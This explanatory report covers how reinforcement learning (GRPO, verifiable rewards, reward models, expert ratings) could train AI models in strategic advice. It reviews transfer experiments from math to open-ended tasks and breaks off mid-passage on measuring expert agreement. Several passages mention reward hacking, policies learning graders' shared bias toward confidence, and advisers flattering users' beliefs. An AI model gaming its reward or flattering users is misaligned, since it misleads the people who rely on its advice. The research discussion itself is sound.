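# Training AI models in strategic judgment when most rewards come from checkable tasks

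## Strategic advice and the rewards used to train AI models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Language models, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time, first learn to predict text from the web. AI companies then train them with reinforcement learning, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming, where a second program can check the answers.

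Strategic judgment is skill at choosing among courses of action under uncertainty, when nobody can repeat the choice or immediately check its quality. A government considering a treaty or a company considering a merger needs it. No program can grade the answers to such questions, so training a model to give strategic advice requires another source of reward.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

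Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule that turns a prompt into a response. The rule involves chance, so the same prompt can produce many different responses, some more likely than others. In training, a response receives a number called its reward.

1. The training software picks a prompt, and the policy writes several responses to it.
2. A grader of some kind gives each response a reward.
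3. The software compares each reward with the others from the same prompt.
4. It adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that the better responses become likelier and the worse ones less likely.

Then it moves to new prompts and starts again, usually for thousands of rounds.

A widely used version of steps 3 and 4 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

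A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy tries a math problem four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Response | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
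| 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it makes response 1 much more likely and the rest slightly less likely. In the basic version, every token of a response gets the same advantage. If a long piece of advice has one wise paragraph and one foolish one, the update makes both more likely or both less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each step of the reasoning separately, but this requires grading each step.

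Two properties of the formula matter for advice. First, if all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. Second, dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72. When the rewards come from an inconsistent grader, a gap of 0.01 may be noise, but the policy moves just as far as it would for the larger gaps. Some developers now normalize over a whole batch of prompts instead, though Lambert gives a different reason, a worry that normalizing within each group favors certain lengths and difficulties.

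The full method also discourages large changes to the policy. Clipping limits how much one round of updates can improve the training objective by changing a response's probability, and a penalty term (the KL penalty) grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

### Programs that check and models that judge

GRPO works with rewards from any source. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards from a program that checks the answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that gave a response a fixed positive reward if it passed the check and zero otherwise.

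The best-documented large case is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For math, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming, software ran the model's code against prepared tests. The model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, for a total of more than five million graded responses over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

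Math and code suit automatic checking because the answer key or the tests exist before training starts. The check takes so little compute that it can be run millions of times, it gives the same result every time, and the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. But the check doesn't grade the reasoning, so a model that reaches the correct number by a bad argument gets full reward. That is tolerable when people want the number, but much less so when they want the argument.

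The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, serves qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful or pleasant to read. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people see two responses and pick the better one, and use these to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally they train the policy to score well with the reward model. The usual formula for the second step, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

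P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores one point higher than the other response, there is a 73 percent chance that people prefer it. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, it can score responses that no person has read, which makes the method affordable at scale.

A reward model's score is a measurable proxy for the quality developers want. A model trained under strong pressure to raise that score will find responses that raise it without improving quality, which researchers call reward hacking. For general prompts, the *DeepSeek-R1* team used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people. The judge compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order to offset any bias toward the one shown first. The team also kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths overall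 to limit the effect of length. They still used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. They did not use learned reward models for math and code. For tasks without a reliable grader, they wrote, scaling up reinforcement learning "remains an open challenge."

Developers have since put far more computing power into this part of training, and some have split it up. Lambert traces one recipe through several models of 2026. A company trains a separate specialist model for each field, with heavy reinforcement learning in that field, and then trains one final model to take on the skills of all the specialists. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. A company could use the same recipe to add a specialist in strategic advice, but it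 would still have to decide what to reward.

### Why advice resists scoring

In a hypothetical case, a company has finished a new AI model, but the last round of tests found a flaw. The board asks an AI adviser whether to release the model now or delay three months. The adviser's memo contains facts (what the tests showed, what the customers' contracts require), predictions (how likely a rival is to release first, how likely the flaw is to cause a serious incident), the reasoning that connects them, and a recommendation.

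Suppose a developer wants to train the adviser with GRPO, and the policy has written sixteen memos, nine recommending release and seven recommending delay. The natural way to reward each memo is by how the company fares, but those results come months or years later. Even much shorter waits cause trouble. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its team made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating the work took too long, even though evaluation only required a computer to run tests.

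Waiting to see how the release goes would not reliably show whether the advice was good. If releasing now carries a one-in-ten chance of a serious incident, the release will go well nine times in ten, and a model that dismissed the danger in its memo will then get full reward. This kind of luck averages out over hundreds of similar cases. A program can run the same test on a million answers, but a board makes this decision only once and can't repeat it with everything else held fixed.

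The missing comparison is a bigger problem for GRPO because the method learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. If the board chooses to release, the seven memos for delay have no outcome to score. The nine for release have one, but nobody can say whether it was good without knowing what three months of repairs would have brought. Even a profitable release may have been worse than this unseen alternative, which economists and philosophers call the counterfactual.

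The directors may also want different things. One might care most about the users whom the flaw could hurt, and another about the company's survival against a richer rival. They could agree on every fact and probability in the memo and still disagree about the recommendation. A developer who scores the outcome as a single number is choosing how to weigh these goals, deliberately or not, and the model will learn that weighting.

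Some parts of the memo can be checked. Someone with the test results can verify the facts today, and some of the predictions can be verified later, such as whether the rival releases within three months. But the board is paying for the reasoning and the recommendation, and there is no answer key to check those against.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), provides useful terms for these differences. The paper is about research on making AI safe, but its terms apply equally well to advice. It places tasks on a spectrum taken from the researcher Jan Leike. At one end are crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp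 tasks. At the other end are fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Hardly anyone can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognize one easily, so a developer can train a model on their judgments. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A developer can reduce random errors by averaging the judgments of more graders, but averaging doesn't remove an error the graders share. If they share a liking for confident memos, for example, a policy trained on their approval learns to sound confident.

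Different parts of the memo fall across the whole range, from crisp to hard to supervise. Its account of the test results is close to crisp. Whether it reads clearly is a fuzzy question, but most directors could judge it. Whether it gives the right weight to a rare disaster is probably hard to supervise, since experienced people get such questions wrong in similar ways. This is a guess about strategy in general, and fields surely differ. For example, a chess coach sees the results of hundreds of games, which is far more feedback than a diplomat gets.

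People have long dealt with poor judgment on hard questions by correcting it afterward. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that an aether carried light waves until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. They say such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology. In AI safety, they worry that the test itself may be a catastrophe, if an overconfident assessment leads someone to deploy a dangerous system. Few business decisions are that extreme. A board that releases a flawed product will usually survive to learn something from it, but only about one product in one market, with no comparison to show how much the advice mattered.

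### Who wants AI strategic advisers

Much of the demand for such advisers comes from people who worry about advanced AI and expect decisions about it to come fast. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes forecasting and planning tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that could keep leaders from making catastrophic decisions when events move quickly. The paper argues that speeding up these tools even by months is worthwhile because they need to arrive before the dangers they address. It also recognizes the shortage of training signals and suggests collecting datasets of known decision-making errors and building ways to grade performance, since a good metric permits the rapid automated learning that worked for the Go program AlphaGo.

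A later set of sketches, Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, describes tools that would give anyone scenario planning and forecasts on request, with forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. A reader with experience in scenario planning objected that the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think, and that leaders who receive four finished options may never consider a fifth. If so, a memo could deserve a high grade and still make the board worse at its job.

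In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that many people and governments could recognize a common danger and agree on a response if they had AI advisers that they rightly trusted and that reasoned by shared methods. His main example is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. He also lists doubts, including that advisers may flatter each user's existing beliefs and that it may be too hard to check whether their advice is wise.

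*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, a forum post by a developer of decision-analysis tools, makes the broadest case. It calls for systems that could identify which public companies would gain by firing their chief executives, or which forms of government best promote economic development. The author guesses that a 20 percent better grasp of overall strategy might add only half a percent to an organization's profits, but considers the work neglected and feasible with existing technology. One commenter replied that the tricky part is testing such a system. The author agreed, and added that people should be equally suspicious of most human advisers, who have rarely passed such tests.

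The author argues that models trained to code have also become better at things no test measures well, such as simplicity and clear documentation, and so disputes the common claim that AI improves only where programs can check its work. The post gives no measurements of this improvement. Coding models learn from people's preferences as well as from tests, so either could have caused it.

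## Does training on math and code improve judgment?

To separate the effect of checkable tasks from that of people's preferences, researchers have to train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results. They also need a precise claim to test, because training on math and code could affect a model's judgment in several ways.

Suppose a developer measures a model's judgment before and after training it only on these checkable tasks. The model's judgment might get worse, perhaps because the training overwrites something it had learned from ordinary text. It might also stay the same, or improve more slowly than the model's checkable skills. Slower improvement is hard to establish because the skills are measured on different scales, and eight points on a math test may be a larger or smaller gain than twenty points on a test of advice. It is more useful to compare the change in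 judgment with the improvement the developer would have gotten by spending the same effort training the model on open-ended tasks.

Reinforcement learning on math improves open-ended conversation, but the evidence suggests it does so more slowly than training on conversation directly. In the main experiment, training on conversation helped about 1.4 times as much on one test and 2.2 times as much on another. The effect on strategic judgment is less certain, because the best experiments on transfer (when training on one kind of task improves another) didn't test strategy.

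### Separating the prompts from the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained only to predict text. Every run used the same PPO settings and went through 5,000 prompts fifteen times. The runs differed only in where the prompts came from and how responses were rewarded.

Some runs used competition math problems. Others used questions with known answers from many fields, mostly science and engineering but with some business, economics and history ("Web" in the table below). A third set of runs used ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher wanting help with a science project or a traveler looking for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with the known one, or a reward model, which scored the whole response without using a known answer.

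The team then tested each model on math (MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems), code (HumanEval) and open-ended conversation. In the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, since LLM judges tend to rate long answers higher.

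| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

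The choice of prompts made little difference to performance on math and code. The chat run nearly tied with the math run on MATH500, although only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The math run did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3 percent on the AIME against the chat run's 11.7. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from its own training. Another possibility is that the starting model could already solve many of these problems and that almost any reinforcement learning brings the ability out. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4.

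The runs differed widely on conversation. Training on math with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.6 points, which is 45 percent of the 56.9 points that chat training added. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71 percent of the gain from chat training. So math training transferred only partly to conversation, although chat training transferred almost completely to math.

The effect of changing the reward depended on the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were math problems and 12.7 points when they were Web questions. Yin and colleagues explain that the choice of reward matters more when responses can differ in more than their final answer. Two memos on the same merger can differ in almost everything, so the choice probably matters a lot for strategic advice.

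### What the conversation scores measure

Part of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 probably has little to do with judgment. The starting model had never learned to behave like an assistant. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of its responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3 percent after math training. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will win many more comparisons even if its ideas are no better.

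Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, and found almost no benefit. Training on math with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8 to 23.3, and training on Web questions with a verifier raised it to 23.0. On Arena-Hard, one of these runs gained about a point and the other lost about a point. This is a weak test of transfer because the training added little math skill that could transfer (MATH500 rose from 43.6 to 46.8 in the math run and fell to 42.6 in the Web run). But chat training improved math just as little and still raised AlpacaEval 2 to 35.1. A company that wants a strategic adviser will start from a model that already follows instructions, so the Llama result may be the better guide to what more math training would do.

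The pattern held when the team repeated four of the runs on a model twice as large. The larger model scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on math with a verifier and 63.6 after chat training. Both models are still much smaller than commercial ones, and they wrote fairly short responses without the long reasoning that commercial models produce before they answer. Longer reasoning might carry over better to other tasks, since a habit of checking its own work could help a model with a memo as well as a proof, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

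The choice of judge changed the size of the gap. When the team replaced the original judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from Google, the math run's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat run's fell from 61.2 to 21.9. The chat run's lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

A more serious problem is that the reward model and the judges both measure which response someone would prefer, so chat training gave the model practice on something close to the test. About a tenth of the chat prompts concerned business and finance, but no one checked whether the answers were good business advice. If the judges favor confident answers, a model can score higher on these tests without improving its strategic judgment. The effect of math training on judgment might be larger or smaller than 29.9 suggests.

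### Mixing checkable and open-ended prompts

Commercial developers train on both math and chat prompts, and Yin and colleagues tried several ways to combine them. In some runs they used half of each, still 5,000 prompts in total. In others they did a full run on one kind and then a full run on the other, which doubled the amount of training.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
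| Math and chat together, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Math (verifier) and chat (reward model) together | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math (verifier), then chat (reward model) | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat (reward model), then math (verifier) | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat (reward model), then Web (verifier) | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Every combination kept the gains in math and added most of the gains in conversation. Using a verifier for the math half seemed to help math a little and to lower the AlpacaEval 2 score by several points. That drop may depend on how the team scaled the rewards. The reward model's scores were on a larger scale than the verifier's ones and zeros, so the team divided them by 20. A different divisor would have given the chat half more or less influence over the policy.

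Small differences in the table mean little, because the team repeated only one of these runs with a different random seed, and that run's MATH500 score moved by two points. When math training followed chat training, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more, from 61.2 to 52.2. This suggests that a final round of math can undo some of what a model learned from open-ended prompts. Training on web questions after chat did almost no harm. A developer who adds advice to a model's training can therefore keep the math, but would be wise to test the model's advice again after any later round of math.

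The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, while the math score rose by less than three points over the same range. The larger runs also had more rounds of training, so the extra prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

### When math training makes other skills worse

There is some evidence that math training damages other abilities, but mainly when models are trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses instead of trying their own and receiving rewards. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Many had improved at math without improving elsewhere, and the models trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

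To compare the models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts with the relative gain on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and averages these gains over a group of benchmarks:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in math)

An index of 100 means the other skills improved as much as math in relative terms, and a negative index means they got worse.

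Because the 20 models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy with GRPO on math problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems, using only solutions with correct answers. The scores below come from the tasks that need little reasoning.

| Benchmark | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
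|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognizing made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, for an index of +29.3, and imitation lowered all four, for an index of −41.2. But the positive index depends heavily on one benchmark, CoQA. The CoQA score rose 182 percent from a starting score of 10, while the other three gains average about 8 percent. Without CoQA the index would be about 5. Such a low starting score on simple questions about a conversation also suggests that the untrained model was failing to answer in the expected form, as the small Qwen model often did. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning on math did not harm these skills, but weak evidence that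 it improved them.

Huan and colleagues think imitation does more damage because it pulls the model toward another model's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts responses the model already produces. Their finding that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the model's words much less supports this explanation. Their measurements of the models' internal activity fit it less well. On the tasks in the table, the two copies' activity had moved almost equally far from its starting point (36.9 and 38.2 on the team's scale), though one copy had improved and the other had lost more than half its average score.

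The newer runs by Yin and colleagues show a similar contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. When they trained their small Qwen model to imitate 5,000 worked math solutions, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 43.4 to 10.1, and its AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed. After reinforcement learning on math, the GPQA score was still 43.4. This suggests a risk in teaching strategy by having a model imitate expert memos, although direct fine-tuning beat reasoning learned by reinforcement in an experiment on judging research ideas (see "Records of past choices and simulated contests").

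### Strong engineering and weak research decisions

Commercial models have had far more training than any of these, and one experiment tested them on work that requires both checkable skill and judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and a code editor. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

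Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and separate credits for the computer time its experiments needed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. This method avoids some of the usual problems in grading open-ended work, because the agents couldn't find the answers online and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

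The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show several poor decisions. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing worked. Both left more than half of their running-cost budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

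The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human experts. They had also listed numerous minor complaints, and the agents gave the serious and trivial ones about equal weight. A strategic adviser could fail in the same way by giving every risk the same amount of space in a memo. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognized good research could supply the reward for training better researchers. They couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers could do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

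A second test, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had similar results, except in how the agent wasted its resources. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left by the time it found a candidate solution worth testing at scale.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have favored their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclose a possible bias, since they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked judgment, creativity or something else. The agents had to hand in something, which may have pushed one of them toward its negative result. The researchers plan to repeat the work with newer models.

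Kirgis and colleagues didn't vary how the models were trained, so their experiment can't show whether, or how much, training on code helped the agents' judgment. It does show that a model can be excellent at engineering and still make poor decisions about a project. Research should also be an easier case than strategy, since an agent can run an experiment and see the result within hours.

### How far might the skill carry over?

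Some AI developers expect the gap to close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that he was 90 percent confident AI would match what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Apart from wars and similar disruptions, his main remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" of a reliable path to AI that can do them, because Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others.

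Patel objected that emphasizing verification seemed to show a lack of faith in generalization, since people get better at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei replied that in the scenario where AI falls short, models master everything verifiable and many of those skills carry over, but some areas are still not covered.

Amodei bases his optimism on the earlier stage of training, when models learn to predict text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and performed poorly on other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize broadly only with GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the web. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. He has access to unpublished results, but he also sells these models, and he gave no measurements of the transfer in the interview.

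The experiment by Yin and colleagues gives this argument limited support. Training on verifiable questions from many fields instead of math problems raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 29.9 to 35.1. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point on about 46 times as many such questions, and it scored 30.3. Wider subject matter made little difference when every question had one right answer. But Amodei has in mind a much wider range of tasks and much larger models.

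A more cautious view is that skill carries over only partly. In an online forum exchange, one participant guessed that tasks without a check get less than 10 percent of the proportional improvement seen on checkable tasks. Another guessed that, even between closely related skills such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer, a developer needs three to ten times as many training samples to match direct training. Strategy is much further from math, so less skill would presumably carry over.

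In the chat results, 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model improved AlpacaEval 2 scores more than 5,000 math problems with a verifier did. This roughly implies that one chat prompt was worth more than five math problems at that level. Even a ratio of ten to one might be acceptable, because math costs much less to grade than strategic advice. But that assumes enough math would eventually produce the skill, and the General-Reasoner score looks more like a plateau. If it is one, more math would not improve the skill past that level.

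### Whether strategy needs a different kind of reasoning

Several management scholars think the difficulty has a more fundamental cause than the amount of training. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) is a set of short essays they published in *Strategy Science* after debating the question at a conference in Utah.

Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy. In his account, a strategist forms a theory about how to create a new kind of value, often a theory that most people reject, and then acts on it, while a language model recombines patterns from past text. He imagines a model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. The model's answer would be that Galileo was wrong, because that was the view in most of the texts. Felin adds that models learn what works on average, whereas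 a strategist needs to know what will work for one unusual company.

The Galileo example is less decisive than it looks because Galileo had a telescope. A person who had only read the books of 1633 might have reached the same conclusion as the imaginary model. Felin points to real models trained only on text written before a cutoff such as 1913 and says they can't reason about the future either, but his essay reports no test scores for them. His argument also fits text prediction better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers whether or not anyone had written a similar solution before. But its training relied on an answer key, and nobody in 1633 had one for questions about the solar system.

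Felipe Csaszar draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. He thinks AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy more verifiable, with prediction tasks, expert comparisons of plans, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. In reply to Felin, he argues that people also learn only from the past. He notes that chess and Go programs combined a rough evaluation of positions with a search through enormous numbers of moves, and he thinks strategic planning could do the same. A rough evaluator is riskier in business than in chess, where each game ends with a clear result. If the evaluator overrates a certain kind of plan, a wider search will find more plans of that kind. As early evidence, Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a startup accelerator. Those ratings show that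 the plans appealed to investors, but the businesses might still have failed.

Jessica Hullman's view falls between these positions. She expects further training to work for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, where past results can serve as the correct answers. She doesn't see what the correct answers would look like for large decisions that depend on a new idea. She also notes that reinforcement learning usually keeps a model fairly close to what it learned from text, because moving far away makes its behavior unstable. The KL penalty in GRPO discourages such movement.

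Karim Lakhani thinks critics hold AI to a standard that no one meets. Executives rarely use formal causal reasoning either, and even experienced dentists in one of his laboratory's studies missed about half of the cavities. He also argues that much innovation, including the Wright brothers' airplane, recombines old ideas. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI can't help with strategy at all, but it doesn't show that the help comes from training on math.

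Mari Sako distinguishes between exams, which give the student a problem, and strategy, which requires deciding what the problem is. Every math prompt in RLVR sets a question with a known answer, so the model gets no practice in asking whether it is the right question. It can become very good at choosing between stated options without learning to suggest another. For example, a board might ask whether to release its model now or in three months, when it might do better to release it to a few customers first.

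James Evans offers a reason some of the skill might transfer anyway. He reports that models rewarded only for correct answers, including DeepSeek-R1, begin to generate opposing arguments as they reason, and that they do this more on harder problems. Weighing objections is useful in strategy too. But the right answer settles an argument about a math problem, and the model has learned from millions of cases which side was right. Strategic arguments are rarely settled so clearly, so a model could keep the habit of raising objections without being able to tell which ones matter. The agents in the research experiment had that difficulty with their reviewers.

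### Testing strategy directly

Researchers have started to build benchmarks for business strategy. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) combines management consulting cases with serious games (simulations designed for training). *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses open-ended questions about business school cases, such as how to advise a hospital's chief medical officer. Publishers license these cases, which makes models less likely to have been trained on them. *Seeing Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for executive decisions use only text, while executives also work from charts and other visual material.

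*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that leading models write coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt when conditions change, respond to competitors, or find a position that sets a company apart. Similarly, the agents in the research experiment began with sensible hypotheses but handled setbacks badly. A single memo may therefore be a poor test of strategic judgment, since it shows only the first plan.

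A finished model's benchmark score doesn't show which part of its training produced it. To isolate the effect of math and code, a developer could adapt the design that Yin and colleagues used. The developer would start with a model that already follows instructions, so that graders wouldn't mistake better formatting for better judgment. One copy would train on math and code with a verifier, and another on open-ended business questions with a reward model. Both copies and the original would then answer the same unseen strategy cases, including some where a rival responds or new information arrives halfway. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each kind of training would need several runs, because a difference of two or three points between single runs could easily be chance.

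## Expert ratings as a training signal

Besides grading a final test, experts can rate a model's strategic advice during training, and their ratings can serve as the reward. This is ordinary RLHF with better-qualified raters. It doesn't require an answer key or waiting to see how the advice turns out, but the policy learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge.

### From pairs of memos to a reward

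The developer starts by choosing the experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with work by human professionals. To qualify, they needed at least four years of experience in their occupation (the average was 14) and a record of promotion or recognition, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The OpenAI team wanted to test models, but the same procedure could supply data for training them.

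Next, the experts compare pieces of work. In GDPval, an expert saw the client's request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled responses, then ranked the responses and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At an hour per pair, one expert would need about 33 working years to judge the 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek used for its reward model.

For the board's decision about its flawed AI model, an expert might compare two versions of the adviser's memo. Version A recommends a three-month delay and version B recommends release now. Once the experts have chosen, the developer fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which can also take this form:

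P(experts prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives version A a score of 1.2 and version B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that an expert prefers A is 0.69.

The training software compares this prediction with the expert's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice, so it is 0.37 if the expert picks A and 1.17 if the expert picks B. The software then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. If ten experts judge this pair and seven prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

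The scores therefore reflect how often experts prefer a memo, not how much better they think it is. If nine of ten experts slightly prefer memo A to memo B because A's summary is clearer, A leads by 2.2 points. If six of ten think following B would ruin the company and the other four find B slightly better, A leads by only 0.4.

The formula also puts every memo on a single scale, which hides disagreements about goals. If 60 percent of the experts care most about users' safety and 40 percent about the company's survival, memos that prioritize safety score higher. Training then pushes the policy toward those memos, even though many experts would have chosen ones that prioritize survival.

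Finally, the developer trains the policy against the reward model's scores. The policy gradually starts to write memos unlike any that the experts compared, and the scores for those memos are guesses. A careful developer would collect new comparisons as training continues.

### How far experts agree

Reliability measures how consistently different experts give the same verdict, and validity measures how often that verdict is right. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, as when nineteenth-century physicists wrongly agreed that the aether existed.

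Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

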